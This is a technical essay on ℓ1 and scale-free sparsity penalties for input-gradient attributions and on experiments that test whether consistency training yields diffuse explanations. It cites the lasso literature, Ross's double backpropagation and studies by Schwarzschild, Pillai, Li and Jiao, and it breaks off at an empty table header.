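For a single coefficient w, the derivative of λ|w| is λ for every positive w, however small, while the derivative of λw² is 2λw. The ℓ1 penalty therefore pulls a coefficient of 0.001 towards zero as hard as it pulls a coefficient of 1, whereas the squared penalty pulls the smaller one only a thousandth as hard. Because the squared penalty barely pulls near zero, even a barely useful feature keeps a small coefficient. The ℓ1 pull is still λ there, so a coefficient stays at exactly zero if moving it away from zero would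 reduce the task loss at a rate below λ.

Linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty is known as the lasso, a name introduced by Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. For standardised, uncorrelated features, Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give both solutions in terms of the ordinary least-squares coefficient $b_i$:

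$$\text{lasso: } \operatorname{sign}(b_i)\,\max\!\left(|b_i| - \tfrac{\lambda_1}{2},\, 0\right), \qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{b_i}{1+\lambda_2}.$$

The lasso reduces the size of each least-squares coefficient by a fixed amount and stops at zero, which is called soft thresholding. Ridge regression, which uses the squared penalty, divides each one by a constant. If the least-squares coefficients are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), a lasso with λ₁ = 0.4 gives (0.2, 0, 0, 0), and the Gini index rises from 0.15 to 0.75. Ridge with λ₂ = 1 gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the index stays at 0.15.

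However, subtraction only amplifies existing differences. If the four coefficients are all 0.25, the lasso lowers them equally, so they reach zero at the same time.

Tibshirani also explains the zeros with a picture. For two coefficients, the condition $|w_1| + |w_2| \le t$ describes a diamond with its corners on the axes. The curves of equal squared error are ellipses, and the smallest ellipse that reaches the diamond often touches it at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The corresponding region for ridge is a disc, which has no corners.

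The lasso and ridge differ more when features are correlated. Tibshirani considers data from the model $y = 6x_1 + 3x_2$ with two standardised features. When both coefficients are positive, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each, whatever the correlation, so limiting the sum of their absolute values to 3 gives (3, 0). Minimising the mean squared error plus the sum of squared coefficients, as ridge does, gives (3, 1.5) for uncorrelated features. With a correlation of 0.9, it gives about (3.08, 2.81), which nearly removes the two-to-one difference in the data.

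The same subtraction can undo the averaging that a consistency penalty causes. Recall the problem in which exactly one of four features is relevant for each input. With μ = 9, the consistency penalty left the relevant feature with 0.325 and each of the others with 0.225. If the loss also includes λ times the ℓ1 norm of each attribution, the positive entries at the optimum satisfy

$$(1+\mu)\,a_j = e_j + \mu\,\bar a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},$$

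where $\bar a$ is the average attribution and the last term applies to every entry. Averaging over j gives $\bar a = 1/d - \lambda/2$, so each entry is its old value minus λ/2. At λ = 0.45 the list becomes (0.1, 0, 0, 0). It now names the right feature and nothing else, although the entry is a tenth of its correct value of 1. This is the remedy at its best, in a problem where the loss can compare each attribution with the correct one.

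### From coefficients to the gradients of a network

For a linear model, the input gradient is the list of coefficients, so an ℓ1 gradient penalty is simply the lasso. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, by contrast,

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j\ \text{active at}\ x} v_j\, w_{ji}.$$

Each gradient entry is now a sum of contributions from the hidden units that are active at x, meaning those whose ReLU receives a positive number, rather than a single parameter. The entry can be zero because no active unit uses the feature or because the contributions cancel. Suppose only two hidden units use feature 2, and they contribute +0.3 and −0.3 when active. The gradient for feature 2 is zero where both are active, but +0.3 or −0.3 where only one is.

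A network can therefore depend on few features at each input and on many features overall. Ross and colleagues, who introduced the penalty in *The Neural LASSO*, regard this as the penalty's main advantage over an ℓ1 penalty on the parameters, because the network keeps its flexibility. The drawback is that a feature's gradient can be zero at one input and nonzero at another, as in the cosine example above.

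Leaving out an optional parameter penalty, their loss is

$$L = H(y, \hat y) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_x H\!\left(\tfrac1K, \hat y\right)\Big\|_1.$$

H denotes cross-entropy, so the first term is the usual task loss. The second term contains the cross-entropy between a uniform guess over the K classes and the network's prediction. This cross-entropy is large when the network is certain, so the penalty limits how quickly certainty changes with each feature. Ross and colleagues report that this worked better than penalising the gradients of the probabilities or of the log-odds.

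### One training step

A training step with this penalty has five parts:

1. The software runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the task loss.
2. It differentiates the chosen output with respect to the inputs, which gives the gradient g, and keeps a record of the calculation.
3. It adds λ times the sum of the $|g_i|$ to the task loss.
4. It differentiates the new total with respect to the parameters θ.
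5. It changes the parameters by a small step that lowers the total.

Step 4 differentiates something that is already a derivative, a procedure known as double backpropagation. With $s_i$ for the sign of $g_i$, the quantity it needs is

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_1 = \sum_i s_i\,\nabla_\theta\, g_i = \nabla_\theta\,\big(s\cdot\nabla_x f\big).$$

Small parameter changes leave the signs unchanged unless an entry crosses zero, so the software can treat s as fixed. It then only has to differentiate the slope of f in the direction s, which is a single number, without computing the full matrix of second derivatives.

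A network with a single active unit shows how a gradient step on the ℓ1 penalty changes the weights. Let $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$ with v = 2 and w = (0.5, 0.1). The input gradient is (1, 0.2), and its ℓ1 norm is 1.2. The derivative of this norm with respect to each of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is 2. If λ times the step size is 0.01, the penalty lowers both weights by 0.02, to 0.48 and 0.08, and their ratio rises from 5 to 6. The squared ℓ2 norm has derivatives 4 and 0.8, so penalising it with the same step size and λ lowers the weights to 0.46 and 0.092 and leaves their ratio at 5.

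Neither penalty directly changes the bias b, because b affects the gradient only by switching the unit on or off. The penalty can therefore move the place where the unit switches on only by changing the weights w. This holds for gradients of the raw output. In the loss of Ross and colleagues, the penalty does directly change b, because b affects the probabilities.

According to *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), penalising the gradient of each of C outputs separately multiplies the computation needed for double backpropagation by C, although a better algorithm can cut the running time by up to a third for some activation functions. Ross and colleagues avoid the factor C by combining the outputs into one number before differentiating.

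*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that double backpropagation does not scale to large networks and replaces it with a finite difference. The method moves the input a small distance h along the gradient and compares the losses at the two points, which takes only two ordinary backward passes. The paper does this for the squared ℓ2 norm. The corresponding estimate for the ℓ1 norm is

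$$\|g\|_1 \approx \frac{f(x + h\,s) - f(x)}{h},$$

which moves every feature by the same distance h, up or down according to its sign. A simple adversarial attack changes the input in the same way, hence the link between the ℓ1 norm and adversarial training.

In practice a step of fixed size rarely lands exactly on zero. A weight of 0.005 that moves by 0.02 ends at −0.015, and the next step takes it back to 0.005. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this problem in logistic regression, where an ℓ1 term in the loss produced weights near zero and soft thresholding after each step produced exact zeros. With the Adam optimiser, the number of non-zero weights stayed high however strong the penalty was.

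Soft thresholding works there because the weights are parameters, which the software can set directly to zero. It can't do the same to a network's input gradient, which depends on all the parameters together. Counting "zero" gradients in a network therefore requires a cutoff, such as the one used in the effective number of features, which is one tenth of the largest entry.

The appropriate strength λ depends on whether the code sums or averages the penalty over examples, features and classes. Ross and colleagues therefore choose the ratio between the two loss terms at the start of training and calculate λ from it.

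### The cheapest gradient for a required change in output

In a network trained on real data, the task loss mainly requires the output to differ between certain inputs. Suppose it must rise by 1 between two inputs whose features differ by δ = (2, 1, 1, 1). A linear function with gradient g meets the requirement if

$$2g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 = 1.$$

Many gradients do, including the four in this table.

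| Gradient | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1)/7 | 0.714 | 0.378 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gradient with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.5, 0, 0, 0). A unit of gradient on feature 1 raises the output by 2, while a unit on any other feature raises it by 1, so replacing gradient on feature 1 with gradient on another feature takes twice as much. The gradient with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (2, 1, 1, 1)/7, where each feature's component is proportional to its movement. The perfectly even gradient also has a smaller ℓ2 norm than the sparse one.

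The general bound follows in two steps:

$$|\Delta f| = \Big|\sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \|g\|_1\,\max_i|\delta_i|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g\|_1 \ge \frac{|\Delta f|}{\max_i|\delta_i|}.$$

If the features change by $\delta$ and the output changes by $\Delta f$, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is at least $|\Delta f|/\|\delta\|_\infty$, the size of the output change divided by the largest change in any feature. A gradient reaches this minimum only if it is zero on all features except those that change most and every nonzero contribution has the same sign as $\Delta f$. The ℓ2 norm is at least $|\Delta f|/\|\delta\|_2$, and only a gradient proportional to $\delta$ reaches that minimum.

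For a curved function, the bound applies to the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. The norm at the endpoints can still be zero if the function is flat there and steep in between.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this pairing. The dual norm of g is the largest value of g·δ over all movements δ whose norm is at most 1. If the limit applies to the largest movement along any single axis, the dual norm is ℓ1, which favours gradients along one axis; if it applies to the ℓ2 length of the movement, the dual norm is also ℓ2.

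The example also shows that the penalty selects the feature that changes most between the two inputs, which need not be the one that matters. If the outcome really depends on feature 2, we cannot tell this from these two inputs, and the model with the lowest penalty relies on feature 1. The explanation (0.5, 0, 0, 0) then describes the model correctly, even though the outcome depends on a different feature.

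Units matter for the same reason. Measuring feature 1 in units twice as large halves its movement from 2 to 1 and removes its advantage. Tibshirani standardises all features before applying the lasso, and Ross and colleagues do the same with their census data, but standardising is also a decision about how to compare unlike features.

### Ties when all features move equally

If the movements are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the output must rise by 1, every list of non-negative entries that sum to 1 reaches the minimum, so F, G and everything between them tie. This is the first of five limits on what the penalty can do. Zou and Hastie prove the equivalent for regression with two identical features, where any same-sign division of the features' combined coefficient is equally good under an ℓ1 penalty.

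Exact ties are rare in measured data. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the lasso has a unique solution with probability one if the feature values come from a continuous distribution. But the unique solution can have an ℓ1 norm only slightly smaller than that of a very different gradient. With movements of (1.01, 1, 1, 1), the smallest possible ℓ1 norm is 0.990, and an even gradient has 0.998. Zou and Hastie observe that the lasso tends to keep one feature from a highly correlated group, and that the choice of feature is arbitrary. If an explanation includes postcode but not neighbourhood income, an auditor should not conclude that income is unrelated to the pattern in the data.

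Other terms in the loss can also break the tie, and a common one breaks it the wrong way. Networks usually train with weight decay, a squared penalty on the parameters. In the theory of Lunk and colleagues, the combined penalty on a linear classifier with weights w is

$$\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2,$$

where α grows with the strength of weight decay. This comes to 1 + 0.97α for F and 1 + 0.5α for G, so any weight decay at all favours the even list. When one feature moves further, the sparse solution is more robust. In the example with movements of (2, 1, 1, 1), the gradient (0.5, 0, 0, 0) remains the cheapest for every α up to 1.

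### Completeness fixes the norm

Penalising the ℓ1 norm of integrated gradients instead would take into account more than the immediate neighbourhood of an input, but if the attributions all have the same sign, it would not favour sparse ones over evenly spread ones with the same sum. Completeness fixes that sum at some value c, so the ℓ1 norm is |c| however the total is divided among the features.

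For a linear function, the integrated gradient of a feature is its gradient times its movement from the baseline. The sparse gradient (0.5, 0, 0, 0) therefore gives the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0), and (2, 1, 1, 1)/7 gives (4, 1, 1, 1)/7. The gradients have ℓ1 norms of 0.5 and 0.714, but both attribution vectors have an ℓ1 norm of 1.

When the signs are mixed, let P be the sum of the positive attributions and N the size of the negative sum. Then

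$$\|a\|_1 = |c| + 2\min(P, N).$$

The network can now lower the penalty either by making its output vary less or by reducing contributions that oppose each other. Neither concentrates the attribution, and the second may remove real information, such as evidence for and against a diagnosis.

A sparsity penalty must therefore either act on gradients, whose sum is not fixed, or use a measure other than the ℓ1 norm. The drawback of using gradients is that a feature with small gradients can still strongly affect the output, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) points out. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has zero gradient at x = 2, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

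### Shrinking the whole function

Halving a network's output halves the ℓ1 norm of its gradients without concentrating them. In regression, this makes the outputs wrong and raises the task loss, but in classification the task loss rises only slightly and no prediction changes. For example, if a two-class network favours the correct class by a margin of 8 in log-odds, halving its output halves the penalty but lowers the margin only to 4 and raises the cross-entropy from 0.0003 to 0.018.

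Lowering confidence is therefore one of the easiest ways for a network to reduce the penalty. Ross and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that their networks had become less certain, and they suggest two reasons: the penalty directly limits how fast certainty can change, and the gradient of a log probability becomes very large when the probability is close to zero.

Erion and colleagues use a related argument against ℓ1 penalties. A model with weight w on one feature has a larger ℓ1 penalty than a model with weight w/(2p) on each of p features. With w = 1 and p = 4, the norms are 1 and 0.5. But the second model both spreads the weight and halves its total. With equal totals the penalties would be equal, so the second model's penalty is lower only because its total weight is smaller.

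Soft thresholding also distorts the entries that survive, because it shrinks important coefficients by the same amount as trivial ones. McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023) compared penalties on networks that model how materials deform in *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, and concluded that ℓ1 produces sparse but strongly biased models. They prefer an ℓ0 penalty, which counts the non-zero parameters and ignores their size. However, n parameters give $2^n$ combinations to consider, and the count stays the same when non-zero values change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

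### Noisy copies of one signal

Suppose each of d features is a copy of the same signal plus its own independent noise of variance σ², and the target is the signal itself, with variance 1. Averaging the copies cancels part of the noise. If the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. With four copies and σ² = 0.2, using a single copy gives an error of 0.2, and averaging all four gives 0.05.

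Now add the ℓ1 penalty, and let S be the sum of the weights. For non-negative weights, the loss is

$$(1-S)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 + \lambda S.$$

For a given S, only the middle term depends on how the weights are divided, and it is smallest when they are equal. Minimising over S then gives

$$w_i = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda/2}{1+\sigma^2/d} \qquad\text{for } \lambda < 2,$$

and zero for larger λ. In the example, each weight is 0.238 without the penalty and 0.119 with λ = 1. At λ = 2 all four vanish. No strength of penalty makes the model choose one copy.

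This remains true if one copy is less noisy than the others. The best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$ for every λ below 2, so a copy with a quarter of the noise variance gets four times the weight, and no weight is zero.

Zou and Hastie's observation that the lasso keeps one feature from a correlated group is compatible with this calculation, which assumes unlimited data. In a small sample, chance differences between nearly identical copies can outweigh the slight benefit of averaging them. Averaging still helps, and Zou and Hastie list as a weakness of the lasso that ridge regression usually predicts better when features are highly correlated and observations outnumber features.

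The even attribution is accurate in this case, since the model uses all the copies. A shorter explanation would require a less accurate model. Neighbouring pixels resemble noisy copies of one another. This may partly explain why Ross found that ℓ1 gradient penalties on small photographs did not produce significantly sparser gradients than squared penalties.

### The same single feature for every input

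A model whose attribution is (1, 0, 0, 0) for every input satisfies any consistency constraint on attributions and has the highest Gini index possible with four features. If the model depends on feature 1 alone, the attribution is also correct. But when the relevant feature varies between inputs, as in the problem with one relevant feature in four, this attribution is right only a quarter of the time. It is no more informative about an individual input than the even attribution, because both are the same for every input.

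It can also be entirely false. The construction of Black and colleagues leaves the gradient free away from a decision boundary, so it can produce a sparse explanation as easily as an even one. Let the features again lie between −1 and 1, and define

$$h(x) = \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{|x_1|}{\eta}\right)\Big(10\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1) + 0.01\,x_2\Big).$$

The class depends only on feature 1, but wherever $|x_1|$ exceeds the small number η, the gradient is (0, 0.01, 0, 0). This gradient is the same at all these inputs and has a Gini index of 0.75, but its only nonzero entry is for feature 2, which never affects the class. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.01, whereas the gradient of the model $10x_1$, which correctly identifies feature 1, has a norm of 10. If no training input falls within η of the boundary, an ℓ1 gradient penalty therefore strongly favours the misleading model.

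In the bank's case, feature 1 would be the postcode and feature 2 might be income. Every applicant would receive a short, stable explanation that mentions income, while the postcode determined every loan decision.

### Measures that ignore scale

Three alternatives to the ℓ1 norm depend only on the proportions of an attribution, not on its size. For a list a of d attributions, not all zero, the Gini index has an equivalent form that suits training, because it needs no sorting:

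$$\mathrm{Gini}(a) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \big||a_i| - |a_j|\big|}{2d\,\|a\|_1}.$$

The entropy treats the attribution as a set of shares:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\|a\|_1}.$$

The entropy of the shares is 0 when one feature has the entire share and log d when all the shares are equal. The ratio $\|a\|_1/\|a\|_2$ runs from 1 for a single feature to √d when all d features have equal magnitude. Training would raise the Gini index, or lower the entropy or the ratio.

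| List | ℓ1 norm | Gini | Entropy | ℓ1/ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1)/7 | 0.714 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1)/14 | 0.357 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.800 | 0 | 1.39 | 2 |

The third list is the second divided by two. Its ℓ1 norm is lower than that of the sparse list, but halving does not change the other three measures. Using any of those three in place of the ℓ1 norm therefore removes the incentive to shrink the whole function.

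The ratio can lose this property in practice, because programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When all the attributions are tiny, the constant dominates and the ratio falls towards zero, below the value for any sparse list. A constant in the Gini formula has the opposite effect, giving tiny attributions an index near 0, the worst value.

All three measures also work under completeness, because they distinguish between divisions of the same total. Erion and colleagues therefore apply the Gini index to expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. These attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output. Integrated gradients normally take 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. Erion and colleagues need only one extra calculation per training step,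 because they draw one random baseline and one point on the path from it to the input, and let the errors average out over training.

The tie under equal movements also disappears, but a smaller one replaces it. Each measure gives its best value to any list with a single non-zero entry, so the four single-feature lists are equally good and the starting point of training may decide between them. For a nearly even list with shares $1/d + r_i$, the entropy falls below its maximum by about $\tfrac{d}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, and the ratio also changes quadratically. Their push towards concentration therefore fades as the list approaches evenness, which is where it is needed. The Gini index grows in proportion to the differences between shares, so its push does not fade.

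Averaging noisy copies still gives better predictions than choosing one, but rewarding a scale-free measure such as the Gini index can outweigh that advantage. In the example with four copies, choosing one raises the error by 0.15, as before, and the Gini index by 0.75. A loss that subtracts κ times the index is therefore lower for the single copy than for the average when κ exceeds 0.2.

None of the three detects a model whose attributions always single out the same feature, because all are computed from the attribution alone. The version of Erion and colleagues even gives such a model a high score. They first average the size of each feature's attribution over the dataset and then compute the Gini index of the averages. If each of four features is the relevant one for a quarter of the inputs, correct attributions average to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and score 0, while attributions of (1,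 0, 0, 0) for every input score 0.75. This version suits a hospital that wants to run fewer laboratory tests, one of the uses Erion and colleagues have in mind. When the goal is to explain individual predictions, the index has to be computed for each input separately.

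## Experiments that check whether consistency training yields empty agreement

A consistency constraint can in theory favour diffuse attributions, but few experiments have checked whether trained networks end up with them. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks so that two explanation methods agree, then tested whether the attribution scores had become uninformative and concluded that they had not. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, found that their image classifiers' heatmaps became diffuse when they left out one part of the loss.

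### Training two explanation methods to agree

Different attribution methods often rank the features behind one prediction differently, and a user then has little basis for choosing between them. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore add the agreement between two methods, $E_1$ and $E_2$, to the loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} \;-\; \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

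Here p is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores, and s is the Spearman correlation, which is the same formula applied to their ranks. The published formula has a plus sign before the bracket, but minimising that would reduce agreement, so they presumably meant the minus sign. In most experiments μ was 0.75, so ranks counted for three quarters of the agreement term. The two methods were input gradients and integrated gradients, because training needs methods that the software can differentiate.

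The three datasets are tables with a yes-or-no target: Bank Marketing (six features, 7,933 training examples), California Housing (seven features, 15,475 examples) and Electricity (seven features, 28,855 examples). The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units each.

One measure of agreement was the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. On California Housing, with λ = 0.5, it rose from 87% to 96% on test data for the two methods in the loss. With seven features there are 21 pairs, so agreement rose from about 18 pairs to about 20. The gain was larger for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss. Their agreement rose from 56%, little better than the 50% expected of two random orders, to 79%. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input.

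Accuracy fell slightly, from 84.9% to 83.2% on California Housing and from 81.3% to 80.1% on Electricity, and hardly changed on Bank Marketing. All three networks stayed more accurate than logistic regression.

Because the agreement spread to methods that were not in the loss, training must have changed the networks themselves. One change was that they became closer to linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues took planes through three test points, fitted a linear function to the network's output on each plane, and found that the fitting error fell as λ rose. Linearity does not determine how the weight is distributed, as F and G show. It also cannot fully explain the agreement, because strong weight decay made other networks similarly linear but barely improved their agreement.

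Because both correlations are centred, the loss does not reward constant scores, but it does little to prevent the scores from flattening if the features keep their order. The study's six agreement measures would also miss this flattening, since they depend only on the order or signs of the scores.

### What the random-feature test can detect

Schwarzschild and colleagues set out to reject the hypothesis that agreement comes only from uninformative scores. Because they had no correct attributions for comparison, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones with no predictive value, and counted how often at least one random feature was among the five with the highest scores. A random ranking would put at least one in the top five more than 98% of the time.

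The table gives the percentage of cases with a random feature in the top five, first for ordinary training and then for training with λ = 0.5.

| Explanation method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient × input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
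| Integrated gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

The percentage fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons, most sharply for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, and Schwarzschild and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. The exception was California Housing, the dataset with the agreement gains of 9 and 23 points, where five of the six methods ranked random features in the top five more often after training. Four of these increases were 1.4 points or less, but SHAP's percentage rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

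The test does rule out one kind of failure, in which training spreads the scores evenly over all the features, including the random ones. That would have moved the percentages towards 98%.

The random-feature test cannot rule out flattening among the real features, and would even reward it. Suppose the six real features of Bank Marketing have scores of (0.90, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the highest-scoring random feature has 0.015. The random feature ranks fourth, so the explanation fails. If the same total is divided evenly among the real features, each scores about 0.167. The random feature then ranks seventh and the explanation passes, although it no longer shows that the first feature dominates.

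The fall from 43.1% to 0.1% therefore has at least two possible causes. Training may have made the gradients less noisy, as one would expect in a more linear network, or it may have raised the scores of weak real features. The rise for SHAP on California Housing is just as ambiguous. If the network came to rely on only three of the seven real features, the other two places in the top five would go to whichever remaining features scored highest, even if their scores were small, and some of those would be random features.

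Computing the Gini index or the effective number of features on the real features alone would help distinguish these possibilities. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not report either measure.

### Heatmaps that have to follow the image

Pillai and colleagues require heatmaps to move with the image, as *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* did in 2020. Their heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of one internal layer by their effect on the class score, sums them, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the image's size.

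They foresaw that a network could meet the requirement with a blob in the middle of every image or with heat spread evenly, so they added a contrast with other images. Let $a_i$ be the heatmap of image i after the same shift, crop or flip as the image, and let $b_j$ be the heatmap that the network gives for the transformed image j. For a batch of n images, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,b_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,b_j)/\tau\big)},$$

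where sim is cosine similarity and τ = 0.5. The loss falls when $a_i$ matches $b_i$ and rises when $a_i$ also resembles the heatmaps of other images.

If every image has the same heatmap, all the similarities are 1 and the loss is log n, which is 3.47 for the batches of 32 that Pillai and colleagues used for evaluation. A perfect match with no overlap between different images' heatmaps would give 1.65. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had a loss of 3.15 after ordinary training and 2.64 after contrastive training.

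To test whether the contrast was necessary, they also trained networks without it, using only the squared distance between normalised heatmaps of the same image. They then measured the share of heat inside the box annotators had drawn around the object.

| Training on ImageNet | ResNet-18: accuracy | ResNet-18: heat in box | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: heat in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.76% | 54.47% | 76.13% | 54.77% |
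| Consistency with contrast | 66.37% | 65.83% | 74.60% | 71.75% |
| Consistency without contrast | 67.00% | 44.08% | 74.80% | 39.84% |

Without the contrast, the share of heat in the box fell well below its level under ordinary training, while accuracy was slightly higher than with the contrast. This is the strongest evidence among these experiments that consistency training can produce diffuse heatmaps in real networks and that the task loss does not prevent it.

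The collapse was probably incomplete. In a perfectly even heatmap, the share of heat inside the box equals the share of the image that the box covers, whichever network produced it. The two networks had 44.08% and 39.84% of their heat inside the box on the same images, so at least one still produced uneven heatmaps. The measure also cannot distinguish heat that spreads everywhere from heat that gathers on the background. Pillai and colleagues describe the heatmaps as diffused across the image but do not measure the spread directly.

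The comparison replaced the contrastive loss with a squared distance, which already favours spreading if normalisation gives each heatmap the same total. Pillai and colleagues also report no results from a second explanation method for the networks trained without contrast, so it is unclear whether those networks came to use more of the image or only their Grad-CAM heatmaps changed.

Contrast with other images is an imperfect safeguard. Two photographs with a dog in the middle should have similar heatmaps, but the loss pushes the heatmaps apart. When Pillai and colleagues doubled the weight of the loss for ResNet-18, the share of heat in the box dropped to 52.6%, slightly below ordinary training. For ResNet-50, the gain was 17 points with Grad-CAM but less than one point (from 74.8% to 75.5%) with Contrastive Top-down Attention, although the higher starting value left less room for improvement.

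Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, explicitly name the even attribution as a trivial solution to their own constraint. They want explanations to remain reliable on data from new sources, such as a wildlife camera in a new location. Since nobody has photographs of the same scene from every source, they blend two images x and x′ of the same class from different sources. The explanation g of the blend should then match the blend of the explanations, so training reduces the discrepancy

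$$D\big[\,g(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'),\;\; \tau g(x)+(1-\tau)g(x')\,\big],$$

where τ is now the share of the first image. Any heatmap that is the same for every image makes this zero. Li and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty to exclude such solutions.

Li and colleagues' results do not show that the collapse would have happened without the penalty. In their test on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, training with the consistency term alone reduced the discrepancy on images from the held-out source by only 9% relative to ordinary training. Identical even heatmaps would have reduced it by 100%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.1%, and the insertion score, a test of faithfulness, stayed almost the same. The discrepancy should have fallen far more if the network had settled on something like the even solution, as Li and colleagues suggest it may have.

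Li and colleagues also ran the contrastive method of Pillai and colleagues on wildlife camera photographs. It reduced the discrepancy by 61%, but the insertion score fell from 0.584 to 0.298. Either emptier heatmaps or sharp heatmaps in the wrong place would have this effect. Li and colleagues report a batch size of 16 for their image experiments, compared with 256 in the original, so each image was probably contrasted with far fewer others. Pillai and colleagues found a small rise in the insertion score on ImageNet.

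None of these studies reports the Gini index or the entropy of attributions before and after consistency training. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute, a measure of how much of the image an explanation covers. Its explanation method divides the image into regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a score based on the network's outputs. It stops when the chosen regions alone are enough for the network to give the predicted class a score of 0.7. A larger area therefore means that the network needed more of the image to reach 0.7, at least with the regions this search selected.

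For one vision transformer, the area was 55.0% after ordinary training, 59.0% after training with a predecessor of the contrastive method, and 59.5% after training with the contrastive method. For a larger transformer, the figures were 56.9%, 62.5% and 61.0%. Both methods made the explanations more diffuse by about 4 to 6 points, which is far from a collapse.

The same two methods did not make the selected regions more consistent either. Jiao and colleagues measured how much the regions for an image overlapped with those for its mirror image. They lowered the score for large regions, because a region that covers the whole image would overlap perfectly. On a smaller set of ImageNet classes, the first transformer scored 0.14 after ordinary training, and 0.14 and 0.13 after training with the two consistency methods. The networks had learned to give consistent gradient-based heatmaps, but this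 consistency did not carry over to a method based on outputs. It carried over better in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tabular networks.

Jiao and colleagues' own method trains the network to select the corresponding regions in the same order after a transformation. It raised the overlap score to 0.27 and reduced the area to 31.0%. But they use only training examples whose explanations are already compact, and they train the network to recognise the class from the selected regions alone. Both choices favour small areas, so the result does not show that consistency by itself makes explanations more compact. The preprint still contains drafting notes, such as a reminder to check a metric's name and insert it, which is a reason to treat its figures as provisional.

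### Even attributions inside a marked box

With consistency training, evenness is a possible side effect. Some losses that use marked boxes ask for it outright. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compare four such losses for image classifiers. Let M be 1 for pixels inside the box and 0 outside, let A be the positive part of the attribution, and let Â be A divided by its largest value. With N pixels in total, the losses are

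$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ℓ1 loss:}\quad & \tfrac1N\sum_i |M_i-\hat A_i| \\
\text{cross-entropy per pixel:}\quad & -\tfrac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i\log \hat A_i \\
\text{outside-box loss:}\quad & \sum_i (1-M_i)\,\hat A_i^2 \\
\text{energy loss:}\quad & -\frac{\sum_i M_iA_i}{\sum_i A_i}.
\end{aligned}$$

The third loss generalises the one in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It divides by the largest value, so a network can no longer reduce the loss by shrinking all the attributions together. Rao and colleagues keep negative attributions in this loss, but that makes no difference below.

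A row of six pixels with a box around the first four makes the differences visible. Lower values are better for all four losses.

| Attribution | ℓ1 | Cross-entropy | Outside-box | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
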